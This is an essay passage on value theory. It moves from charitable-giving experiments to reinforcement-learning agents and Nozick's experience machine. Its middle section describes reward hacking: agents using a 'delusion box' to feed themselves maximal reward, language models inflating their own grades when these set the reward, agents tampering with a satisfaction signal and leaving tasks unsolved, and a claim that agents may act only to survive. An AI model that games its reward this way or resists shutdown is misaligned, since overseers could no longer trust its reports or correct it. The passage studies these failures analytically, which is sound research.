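Suppose a subject in the token experiment consistently gives $4. She may want the other student to have $4, or she may want the good feeling of having given it, which Andreoni calls *warm glow*. The recipient's payoff comes entirely from her gift, so the two are always equal, and any utility function that explains her choices by the payoff explains them equally well by the gift. More questions of the same kind would test her consistency further but would not show which of the two she wants.

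An experiment can separate the motives only if someone else also gives. Let x be the money a donor keeps, g her own gift and G the total the recipient gets from everyone. Economists call a donor a *pure altruist* if she cares about x and G, a *pure warm-glow giver* if she cares about x and g, and an *impure altruist* if she cares about all three.

Suppose the government takes $6 from a pure altruist and gives it to the charity she supports. She cares only about the charity's total, so she cuts her own gift by $6, which leaves that total and her own spending unchanged. Economists call this complete *crowding-out*. A warm-glow giver gets no glow from the tax, so the charity's extra $6 doesn't affect her, and she gives less only because she has less money.

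Earlier experimenters usually measured crowding-out once and took anything below 100% as evidence of a mixture of motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, show that one measurement isn't enough. They use the utility function

(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g,

where α is the weight on the total and β the weight on one's own gift. The next table works out the best gifts for three donors whose α and β add up to 0.6. The first has all the weight on the total, the second has α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and the third has all the weight on her own gift.

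| Others give | Donor has | Pure altruist | Impure altruist | Warm-glow giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $26.00 | $26.58 | $27.60 |
| $10 | $40 | $20.00 | $21.69 | $24.00 |
| $28 | $46 | $16.40 | $22.33 | $27.60 |
| $34 | $40 | $10.40 | $18.39 | $24.00 |

Between the first and second rows, $6 moves from the donor to the other givers. Crowding-out is 100% for the pure altruist, 82% for the impure altruist and 60% for the warm-glow giver. The last two rows repeat the comparison with more money coming from others. Crowding-out stays at 100% for the pure altruist and 60% for the warm-glow giver, but falls to 66% for the impure altruist. When the recipient already has a lot, an extra dollar does less good, so the impure altruist's wish to give plays a larger part in her decision.

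A single measurement of 82% could also have come from a pure warm-glow giver with β = 0.82. A second measurement would distinguish the two, because the warm-glow giver's would still be 82%. All these donors are consistent, so we have to infer what they care about from how their gifts change when the recipient gets more from other sources.

### Books for a child after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues made the two measurements with 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each participant with a different child whose home had extensive fire damage. A foundation gave a fixed amount for children's books, the participant could add to it, and the American Red Cross delivered the books. Participants knew that nobody else would give the child books. They made decisions for six combinations of foundation gift and personal budget, including the four in the table. One decision,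 drawn at random, took effect.

The donors gave $20.82 on average. When the foundation gave little, crowding-out was 97%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100%. When it gave a lot, crowding-out was 82%, significantly less than 100%. The experimenters would have concluded that the donors were pure altruists if they had taken only the first measurement.

The researchers also raised the foundation's gift without changing participants' own money. A pure warm-glow giver would ignore the increase, but for each extra dollar from the foundation, participants gave 64 cents less at the low level and about 42 cents less at the high level. Pure warm glow therefore cannot explain the behavior of the group as a whole.

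Fitting the utility function to everyone's decisions together gives α = 0.594 and β = 0.021, so warm glow gets only about 3% of the combined weight. Fitting it to each participant separately classifies 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as pure warm-glow givers. The other seven gave all or nothing too often to classify. The individual labels are rough because each person made only six decisions.

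The evidence that crowding-out declines is weaker than the evidence that people care about the child's total. When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues combined the data, they estimated a fall of 18 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.07, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for a decline is stronger in the second comparison, where participants' own money stayed the same (p = 0.013). The prediction of a steady decline also depends on assumptions about the utility function, such as that utility is the sum of the values of money, books and giving.

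The result may not carry over to real taxes. Participants saw a budget and a foundation's gift, and nobody took anything from them. In an earlier experiment by Catherine Eckel and two colleagues, crowding-out was zero or complete depending on how the experimenters described the tax. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also warn against generalizing to every cause. Someone giving to their old university may care much more about the act of giving than someone buying books for a child who has lost everything.

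### Caring about the books or about believing in them

The utility function contains the size of the donor's gift, not a feeling, so the experiment doesn't show that the warm-glow giver is a hedonist or that the pure altruist is a conservationist. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of someone who feels guilty unless she donates a certain percentage of her income. Someone else might think it her duty to donate that percentage, whether or not she would feel guilty otherwise. If they give the same amounts, both count as warm-glow givers in the experiment, although only the first is trying to avoid a feeling.

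The total is ambiguous in the same way. A participant may want the child to have books, or may enjoy believing that the child will have them, whoever pays. Either motive would make her give less when the foundation gives more. Participants knew how much the foundation gave, so their beliefs changed along with the facts. The same is true in the forest case when the only possible outcomes are good news and bad news.

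To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to change what the child gets without changing what the participant believes, or the reverse. For instance, a participant could choose between real books that she will think never arrived and a false report of delivery that she will believe. As in the forest example, she would need a drug to erase her memory of the choice. Surveys about the experience machine avoid this difficulty because people only imagine choosing.

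## Reward-maximising agents with preferences over histories of observations

Someone who builds an artificial agent can decide what it will rank, whereas we have to infer what a donor wants from her gifts. In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error, designers usually build the agent to maximise its total *reward*, a number it receives at each step. Such an agent resembles a hedonist, with the number in place of pleasure. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of some reward.

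### From histories to rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to be true. Their outcomes are *histories*, which are finite sequences o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, … of the observations an agent receives and the actions it takes. A goal is a ranking of lotteries over histories. The environment determines which histories are possible and how likely each is under a given *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, but it isn't part of the goal. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h).

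This already yields a reward of sorts. At each step, we can pay the agent the amount by which its latest observation and action have raised u. But calculating that amount may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues want a reward that depends only on the latest step, and for this they add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step (one observation and one action), and let t·A be the lottery A with t added to the start of every history. For every t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B,

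[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

In terms of utilities, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. To get this formula from the axiom, let A be h and B be the empty history. Then u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step on its own.

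The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals, such as photographing a forest exactly once. Taking a photograph is better than not taking one if the agent has none, but worse if it already has one, and no γ(t) can reverse that preference. An agent with this goal still satisfies the other four axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity instead. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, so an agent might consider speed only when two options are equally safe. Changing the axioms in this way changes the form of the reward, but the outcomes are still sequences of events that the agent observes.

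### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose a conservation group builds an agent to look after a forest, and a camera is the agent's only source of information. In one world, the forest stands and the camera shows trees. In another, loggers have felled the forest and hung a photograph of trees in front of the lens. If the agent acts the same way in both worlds, it has the same history in both. A utility function on histories assigns each history a single number, so both worlds get the same utility.

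This result comes from listing histories as the outcomes and doesn't use any of the axioms. Similarly, treating Savage's consequences as experiences made pressing one button the same act as pressing the other.

Bowling and colleagues also consider goals based on what the agent's designer observes. The designer may see more than the agent does and could tell these two worlds apart by visiting the forest. But any two worlds that look the same to the designer would still count as one outcome.

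A history contains more than an experience, because it records everything the agent has done, even what the agent has forgotten. The donors in the forest example took a drug that erased their memory of the choice. If one paid the rangers and another paid for reassurance, their histories would differ even if their later experiences were identical. An agent with preferences over histories can therefore care about the forest.

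### Rewriting a utility about the world

Let w be a complete course of events in the world, including the forest's fate, and let U(w) be its utility for an agent that cares about the world. Suppose the agent has a fixed *prior*. For any sequence of actions, the prior gives the probability of each w together with the observations that the agent would receive. Now define a utility on histories:

û(h) = Σ P(w | h)U(w),

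where the sum runs over all w. This is the expected value of U given everything the agent has observed and done. For any policy π,

Σ P_π(h)û(h) = Σ Σ P_π(h)P(w | h)U(w) = Σ P_π(w)U(w).

The left side is the policy's expected utility for an agent that ranks lotteries over histories, and the right side is its expected utility for an agent that ranks lotteries over worlds. The two agents therefore rank every policy the same way.

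This works only if P(w | h) is the same for every policy. A policy affects the probability of a history through its chances of choosing each action. Those chances multiply the probability of every w that fits the history by the same factor, which cancels when we condition on the history. If h left out the actions, P(w | h) would depend on the policy. For example, the reading "trees" is good evidence about the forest if the agent left the camera alone, but no evidence if the agent put a photograph in front of the camera.

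Suppose the agent can either send a patrol, which gives the forest an 80% chance of survival, or hang a photograph of trees in front of its camera, which leaves the forest with a 50% chance. Without the photograph, the camera gives the right reading 90% of the time. U is 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't.

| Action | Reading | Chance of reading | û (chance that the forest stands) | Utility if only the reading counts |
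|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | trees | 74% | 0.973 | 1 |
| Patrol | stumps | 26% | 0.308 | 0 |
| Photograph | trees | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

After a patrol, the camera shows trees with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The forest is standing in 0.72 of that 0.74, so the probability that it is standing when the camera shows trees is 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973. For the agent with utility û, the patrol has expected utility 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8 and the photograph has 0.5, so it sends the patrol. For an agent that values only the reading, the patrol is worth 0.74 and the photograph 1, so it hangs the photograph.

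Both agents rank lotteries over the same three histories, and both satisfy the four axioms. If the only outcomes were "trees" and "stumps", every coherent agent that preferred trees would have to hang the photograph, because that would make "trees" certain, while the alternative would give only a 74% chance of it.

The first agent would gain nothing from the photograph even if it could have the patrol as well. The photograph would fix its estimate at 0.8, which is also the average of the estimates it would reach with a clear lens. The agent may even lose by having the photograph, which gives it a reason to keep the lens clear. Suppose it can later replant at a cost of 0.1, and replanting is worth 0.5 if the forest has gone and nothing otherwise. With the photograph in place, replanting only breaks even, because there is a 20% chance that the forest has gone. With a clear lens, the agent can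 replant only when it sees stumps, and its average gain is 0.18 × 0.5 − 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.064, where 0.18 is the chance that the forest has gone and the camera correctly shows it, and 0.26 is the chance that the camera shows stumps.

A utility like û may violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to the forest standing and takes several independent readings, each 90% reliable. A first reading of "trees" raises its estimate by 0.4, to 0.9, and a first reading of "stumps" lowers it by 0.4. After one reading of "trees", another raises the estimate by only 0.088, while "stumps" still lowers it by 0.4. The axiom requires the earlier reading to shrink both changes by the same factor, but only the change from "trees" shrinks. The agent is coherent, but its reward at each step has to depend on what it saw before.

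The rewritten utility function û also fits only one prior. It changes if the agent starts with a different opinion of how reliable its camera is, whereas Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment. û reproduces the agent's ranking of its own policies, but not all its preferences about the world. For example, it can't distinguish a standing forest from a felled one when both produce the same history, although U can.

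Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, include utilities like û in a general theory. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises reward. They replace the reward with any *continuous* utility over histories, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, so it always does better to wait one more step. A wish that nobody ever fell the forest isn't continuous either, unless the agent cares less about later centuries.

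Wyeth and Hutter must also assign a value to histories that end, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after some point. If we interpret this as the agent's death, an agent that maximises reward gets no more reward. But a forest can outlast the agent that protects it, so an agent that cares about the forest may value such a history highly. Wyeth and Hutter's most general utilities allow both valuations.

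### The delusion box

The photograph is a simple form of the *delusion box*. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) uses this box to study agents that can alter their own inputs. The environment's observations pass through the box before they reach the agent. As part of each action, the agent programs the box with a function d, and then receives d(o) in place of the observation o.

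Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box if p is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.74, as it is for the patrol, being about 79% sure that the box exists is enough.

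Two of Ring and Orseau's other agents also use the box. One reaches its goal by receiving certain observations, so it produces them itself. The other wants to predict its observations correctly, so it gives itself predictable ones. Both stop observing the world, but the reward-maximising agent only has to change its reward, so it can still see everything else and isn't deceived about anything. It may also remain active in the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's program, then under certain conditions the agent will behave as if its only aim were to survive.

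Their fourth agent seeks knowledge, and they argue that it won't use the box all the time, because the box can show it only what it has put in. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. But this agent doesn't care about the forest either. It has a reason to observe the world, but it prefers histories that it considered improbable, so an unexpected fire might suit it very well.

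Researchers often call this kind of tampering *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through implanted electrodes. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that if tampering is always available and always brings a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, then tampering brings at least 1 − r more on average.

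Africa and Ting also trained two small language models on three tasks. In one task, a model wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. When its own grades were its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its score on an outside measure stayed near 0.05. When the outside measure was the reward, the model scored about 0.20 on it. On summaries, the grades were too high by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was probably ordinary overconfidence.

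Training rewarded high grades and the models produced more of them, but neither model needs a preference about grades to do this. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a limited signal that their needs were satisfied, and they could refill it themselves. In both tasks, they learned to tamper with the signal to relieve their needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting checked. A small penalty for refilling the signal got them to do the task again. Coherence can't explain what these agents did, because they were failing to maximise.

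### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) responds to the delusion box by basing an agent's utility on its model of the environment. Hibbard gives the example of wanting his dogs to be happy when he can't see or hear them. He judges that they are happy from what he believes about them, and a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were would make it harder to look after them.

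Formally, let q be the program that best explains the agent's history, and let z be a possible sequence of hidden states inside that program. Hibbard's utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)u_q(h, z).

This is the same kind of average as û, but it uses a single learned model instead of the whole prior. Hibbard stresses that the utility must depend on actions as well as observations, because otherwise the agent couldn't take into account that some of its actions would blind it.

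In one of his examples, the agent observes a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own view of the variable. If it keeps watching, it is certain to guess right on three of every four steps and has a 50% chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it averages only 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone.

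This agent has to observe its environment because it scores points for accurate guesses. As Hibbard notes, an agent that had learned an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would have no further need to observe it. Tampering would then neither help nor hurt the agent. His evidence consists of two examples, and the earlier derivation doesn't fully cover his agents, because q can change as the history grows. An agent could conceivably benefit by steering itself towards a model that makes the world look better.

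*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world behind its sensors. Hibbard replied that his own functions were different in spirit. He also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't replace its utility function, because it judges any replacement by its current one.

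The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests describing the things that matter, such as John Smith and his health, and letting the agent find what matches the description in its model. The description may match several things or none. A utility function based on a reading avoids this problem because the designer knows the possible readings in advance.

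### When the model changes

After the agent has found the forest in its model, it may adopt a different one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its utility function no longer determines which states are better. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

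In ordinary learning, such as becoming more confident that loggers have felled the forest, an agent shifts probability between possibilities that it already had utilities for. In an ontological crisis, it encounters possibilities that it has no utilities for, and it no longer has the fixed prior used to derive û.

De Blanc points out that an agent can avoid an ontological crisis if its utility depends only on its observations, as AIXI's does, because the set of possible observations stays the same. He still finds this unsatisfactory, because designers want to change the world and a reward is only a proxy for that. The protection also lasts only while the agent's sensors stay the same. De Blanc assumes they do, and mentions replacement sensors as a problem for later work. An agent that values a certain reading from its camera will need a new utility function if someone installs a different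 kind of camera.

He proposes translating the utilities from the old model to the new one. The agent maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one, and gives the new state the average of their utilities under that distribution. It chooses this mapping, and one in the opposite direction, so that each model's predictions, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible.

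He tests the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the translation matches the right end of the old corridor to the right end of the new one, so the agent still wants to stand there. The middle position in the new corridor corresponds about equally to the two old positions between the ends.

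This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If it had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5, although the agent never decided that the middle was half as good. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

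Two models can also agree on every observation but differ in û, for example if the camera faces real trees in one and a perfect, permanent imitation in the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when two agents that make the same predictions can translate between their hidden variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and prove that no more general conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions. The guarantee also holds under small errors. If "the forest stands" met these conditions, an agent could keep caring about it after changing its model.

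Designers would also need to know what model the agent has learned. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that still choose well when their environment changes. If such an agent always chooses optimally, we can infer from its choices the causes of whatever its utility depends on, and their probabilities. But the theorem applies only if we already know the agent's utility function, so we can't use it to find out whether the agent cares about the forest or about the camera.

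## The experience machine and whether reflection leads a coherent agent to hedonism

The thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) is a human counterpart to the photograph in front of the forest agent's camera. In it, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences two years at a time from a large library, and in the tank you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In a 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget having done so.

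Nozick expects you to refuse, for three reasons. You want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. You want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has long been in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. You may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He adds a transformation machine, which makes you whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which brings about in the world any result you would have produced. He still finds these machines disturbing because they live our lives for us.

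### How a coherent agent could answer

Suppose life in the machine has a pleasantness of 90 and your real life has 60. Let your utility be the pleasantness of your life plus a bonus if that life is real.

| Bonus for a real life | Real life | Machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | machine |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | machine |
| 40 | 100 | 90 | real life |

All three people satisfy the four axioms, because any assignment of utilities does. The second person cares about reality but plugs in anyway, because they value the extra pleasure more. If both lives had a pleasantness of 60, the second person would refuse and the first would be indifferent. So accepting Nozick's offer doesn't make someone a hedonist.

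The conservationist might accept too. She cares only about whether the forest stands, so she has no objection to the tank if her absence doesn't affect the trees, and she would welcome a result machine that protected them. Nozick's reasons for refusing concern how a person's own life relates to reality, which is one of many things outside experience that someone could care about.

A hedonist might also refuse. He will stay out if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the machine will break down and leave him with a pleasantness of 0. Nozick stipulates that the machine works, but people don't always accept such stipulations.

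Nozick's own conclusion is about value. In 1989 he writes that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that this is why we desire it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that majority preferences can't prove this, and that the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Perhaps so many people care about reality because it is good for them. Psychological hedonism is easier to test because it is a claim about what people want. One person who knowingly chose a less pleasant life for the sake of reality would refute it.

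### What people say they would choose

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's 1974 version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused seemed, from their stated reasons, to reject something the story stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could give.

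Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his story, quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022), you learn that someone connected you to a machine by mistake and you have been in it all along. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports how undergraduates with no background in philosophy answered.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to return to it |
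|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind *status quo bias*. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives the example of students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10% did. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions risk aversion as another possible influence.

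These percentages are rough. Only 24 students answered each version, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 13% who chose reality in De Brigard's study with the large majority who choose it in Nozick's, and explains the difference by status quo bias. But the 13% comes from the prison version, where returning to reality meant giving up a great deal of pleasure as well as a familiar life. In the other two versions, about half the students chose to give up everything they knew. People seem to care about familiarity, but also about pleasure and probably about reality.

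The philosopher Basil Smith objected that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine also loses everyone they know. Weijers tested how much relationships matter and described the results in a set of conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a much more enjoyable machine. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group thought they should accept. The machine offered both groups convincing, improved copies of the people they loved. If many in the first group stayed out to be with the originals, they were not indifferent between lives that would feel the same.

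The axioms allow a preference for the familiar. If the description of an outcome includes which life a person is already living, she can coherently prefer to stay wherever she starts, whether in reality or in the machine. Whether this preference is a bias depends on whether it is reasonable to care about keeping one's own life. That question is much like whether Maurice may care about what he has turned down.

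### Two lives that are equally pleasant

Weijers tried to remove the influence of people's preference for the familiar with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students said that the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer. According to Weijers, Boris's divided past accounts for only 12 percentage points of the difference, while choosing for a stranger accounts for another 12 and removing other distractions for 16.

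Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the machine was also far more pleasant, so someone who valued reality could still have recommended it, like the second person in the first table. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and would die if he chose neither life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

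This comes much closer than Nozick's question to testing experience-indifference, the premise that an agent must be indifferent between outcomes that feel the same. Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines his study. The mistake seems less serious to me. People who thought the choice made no difference would presumably have split about evenly between the boxes. When Rowland asked for explanations, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself.

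We can't tell from this result how much reality matters to them. When pleasure is equal, a bonus of 1 is enough to decide the choice, and even someone almost certain that hedonism is true could choose the real life in case it isn't. Philosophers call this the *freebie problem*. The two stories about Boris suggest that many people value reality but value a large increase in pleasure more.

Both surveys asked what would be best for Boris, which may differ from what the respondents would want for themselves. Guido Löhr notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns distort judgments about equally pleasant lives, because a real life can contribute to the world. Such distortion would weaken the case against hedonism as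 a theory of well-being. But someone who prefers a real life because it helps other people isn't a hedonist about what to choose.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive alternatives. They found that 29% of people accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would make their experiences more pleasant. The pill changes how people feel about the world without replacing what they perceive, so this difference fits the idea that some people refuse the machine because they would lose touch with reality. People may also accept the pill more readily because it is more familiar than a tank with electrodes.

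### Satisfaction as fulfilment and as a feeling

Questionnaire answers are first reactions, so a hedonist could accept all these results and still claim that people would change their minds if they thought more carefully about their preferences. One common argument is that people pursue things because getting them would be satisfying, so satisfaction is what they really want.

"Satisfaction" can mean that a desire is fulfilled, because the thing desired happens, or that a person feels contented. The conservationist in the forest case can have either without the other. If the forest stands but she believes loggers have felled it, her desire is fulfilled but she doesn't feel contented. If she wrongly believes it stands, she feels contented although her desire is unfulfilled. Everyone who wants something wants it to happen, but it doesn't follow that they want it for the feeling. The argument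 needs the added premise that people want other things only as means to the pleasure of getting them.

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, gave the classic reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He argued that the pleasure of getting something usually depends on already wanting it. Eating food gives us more pleasure than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Likewise, news that the forest has survived pleases the conservationist because she wanted it to survive. If she had wanted only pleasure, the news would not have pleased her. Nozick similarly argues, in discussing the machine, that we want the experience of doing some things only because we first want to do them.

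Butler's reply defeats the argument from satisfaction, but it doesn't refute psychological hedonism. Elliott Sober pointed out in 1992 that a desire for food could produce pleasure and still exist only because the person wants pleasure. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected sweet taste, can also occur without an earlier desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Matthew Silverstein, who holds that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine.

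Even if Silverstein is right about where desires come from, those desires needn't be for pleasure. The conservationist may have come to love forests because she enjoyed walking in them as a child. She now chooses to save a forest she will never see, even though the choice will leave her believing it is gone. A hedonist who still says she is after pleasure has to attribute to her an unconscious desire that conflicts with her choice, and he would need independent evidence for that desire.

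### Whether only experience can matter

Another argument starts from the premise that something can't matter to you if you never experience it or its effects. This premise is experience-indifference, so the argument relies on an assumption the axioms don't include. The premise can still seem like something anyone would accept after a little thought.

Weijers has noticed that people without philosophical training answer confidently when asked about the general principle, but often contradict themselves when given a case. Someone may say that an event can't affect how well your life goes if you never experience its effects, and then say that an insult behind your back makes your life worse even if you never find out. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman raises the same conflict. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they were all pretending. Nozick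 thinks few of us would want such a life for our children.

Someone who accepts the principle but pities the businessman has to give up one or the other. A hedonist will say that a general principle deserves more trust than a reaction to a story. But the principle is appealing partly because of easy examples in which experience matches reality, so the obvious way to test it is with a case in which they differ. The axioms require only that the person's final ranking be consistent. They don't determine which commitment to give up, just as they don't determine which of several preferences to reverse to repair a cycle.

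A preference is a state of mind, but it can be about something outside the mind, just as an astronomer's beliefs can be about Jupiter. A more careful hedonist might argue that because preferences are mental, everything we care about has to reach us through our minds, but this confuses where a preference is with what it is about. The conservationist's concern for the forest can affect her choices because it is in her mind now, even if she never finds out what happened to the trees.

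### Evolution and our other values

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to challenge many ordinary moral intuitions. Natural selection would have favoured people who cared especially about themselves and their children, whether or not such care was justified, so the fact that it seems right to us is poor evidence that it is right. They think this argument doesn't undermine impartial concern for everyone, because natural selection wouldn't have favoured it. They also defend pleasure as the only ultimate good, and hold that we know pain is bad from what it is like to be in pain.

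One could extend the argument to the conservationist. Perhaps she loves forests because her ancestors found food and shelter in them, and wants true beliefs because people with false ones tended to die young. This leads to hedonism only if an agent should give up any concern whose evolutionary explanation doesn't depend on its being correct, and if the concern for pleasure is an exception.

The exception is hard to justify. Evolution explains the dislike of pain at least as well as it explains a love of trees, since animals that didn't mind injuries would have left fewer descendants. The philosopher Guy Kahane has made this objection to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. They can answer that we are directly aware of how bad pain is and don't have to rely on an intuition about it. Even if this is true, being aware of how bad pain is doesn't show that nothing else is worth caring about.

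The other premise is more plausible for beliefs than for preferences. If I learn that I would believe in ghosts whether or not they existed, I should be less confident that they do. But the conservationist needn't be making a claim that could turn out false, so she can learn the whole evolutionary history of her love of forests and still want this one to stand. If she cared about the forest only because she believed it was objectively good, the history might weaken her concern, but it would give her no new reason to care about her own feelings.

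### One value instead of many

A person with several ultimate values has to weigh them against one another and may do it badly, like the agent who lost an oak by shifting priority between the forest and their own feelings. Having only one ultimate value can seem simpler, and pleasure is an obvious candidate. Scientists prefer simpler theories, so perhaps reflective agents should prefer simpler values. This argument adds to coherence the premise that an agent ought to have the simplest coherent set of preferences.

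Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories, because each additional assumption could be false. An additional aim isn't an assumption, so it doesn't carry that risk. A coherent agent with many aims also has a single scale for comparing them, its utility function. The mixed agent, for example, cares about both the forest and its own belief without ever hesitating or losing an oak.

Even if simplicity did count, it wouldn't favour pleasure in particular. "The forest stands" is at least as simple an aim as "my life feels pleasant", and being indifferent to everything is simpler than either. Pleasure may not be simple, either. Nozick doubts that all pleasures share one felt quality. He calls a feeling pleasurable if a person wants it partly for how it feels, whatever that is like, and he accepts that a masochist can therefore find pain pleasurable. On this definition, a hedonist wants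 all the different feelings he likes, and what they have in common is that he wants them. The hedonist also has to decide how pleasures should combine over a lifetime. Nozick thinks most of us would give up some happiness for a life that improves instead of declining.

Someone who finds hard choices exhausting may still have a reason to want fewer values. The strength of that reason depends on how much they care about the values they would lose.

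### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Philosophers often use "coherent" for a stricter standard than the four axioms, and that standard might succeed where the four arguments failed. The usual test case is the man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He knows that he will suffer as much on a Tuesday as on any other day and that the calendar is only a convention, and when Tuesday comes he minds his pain as much as anyone.

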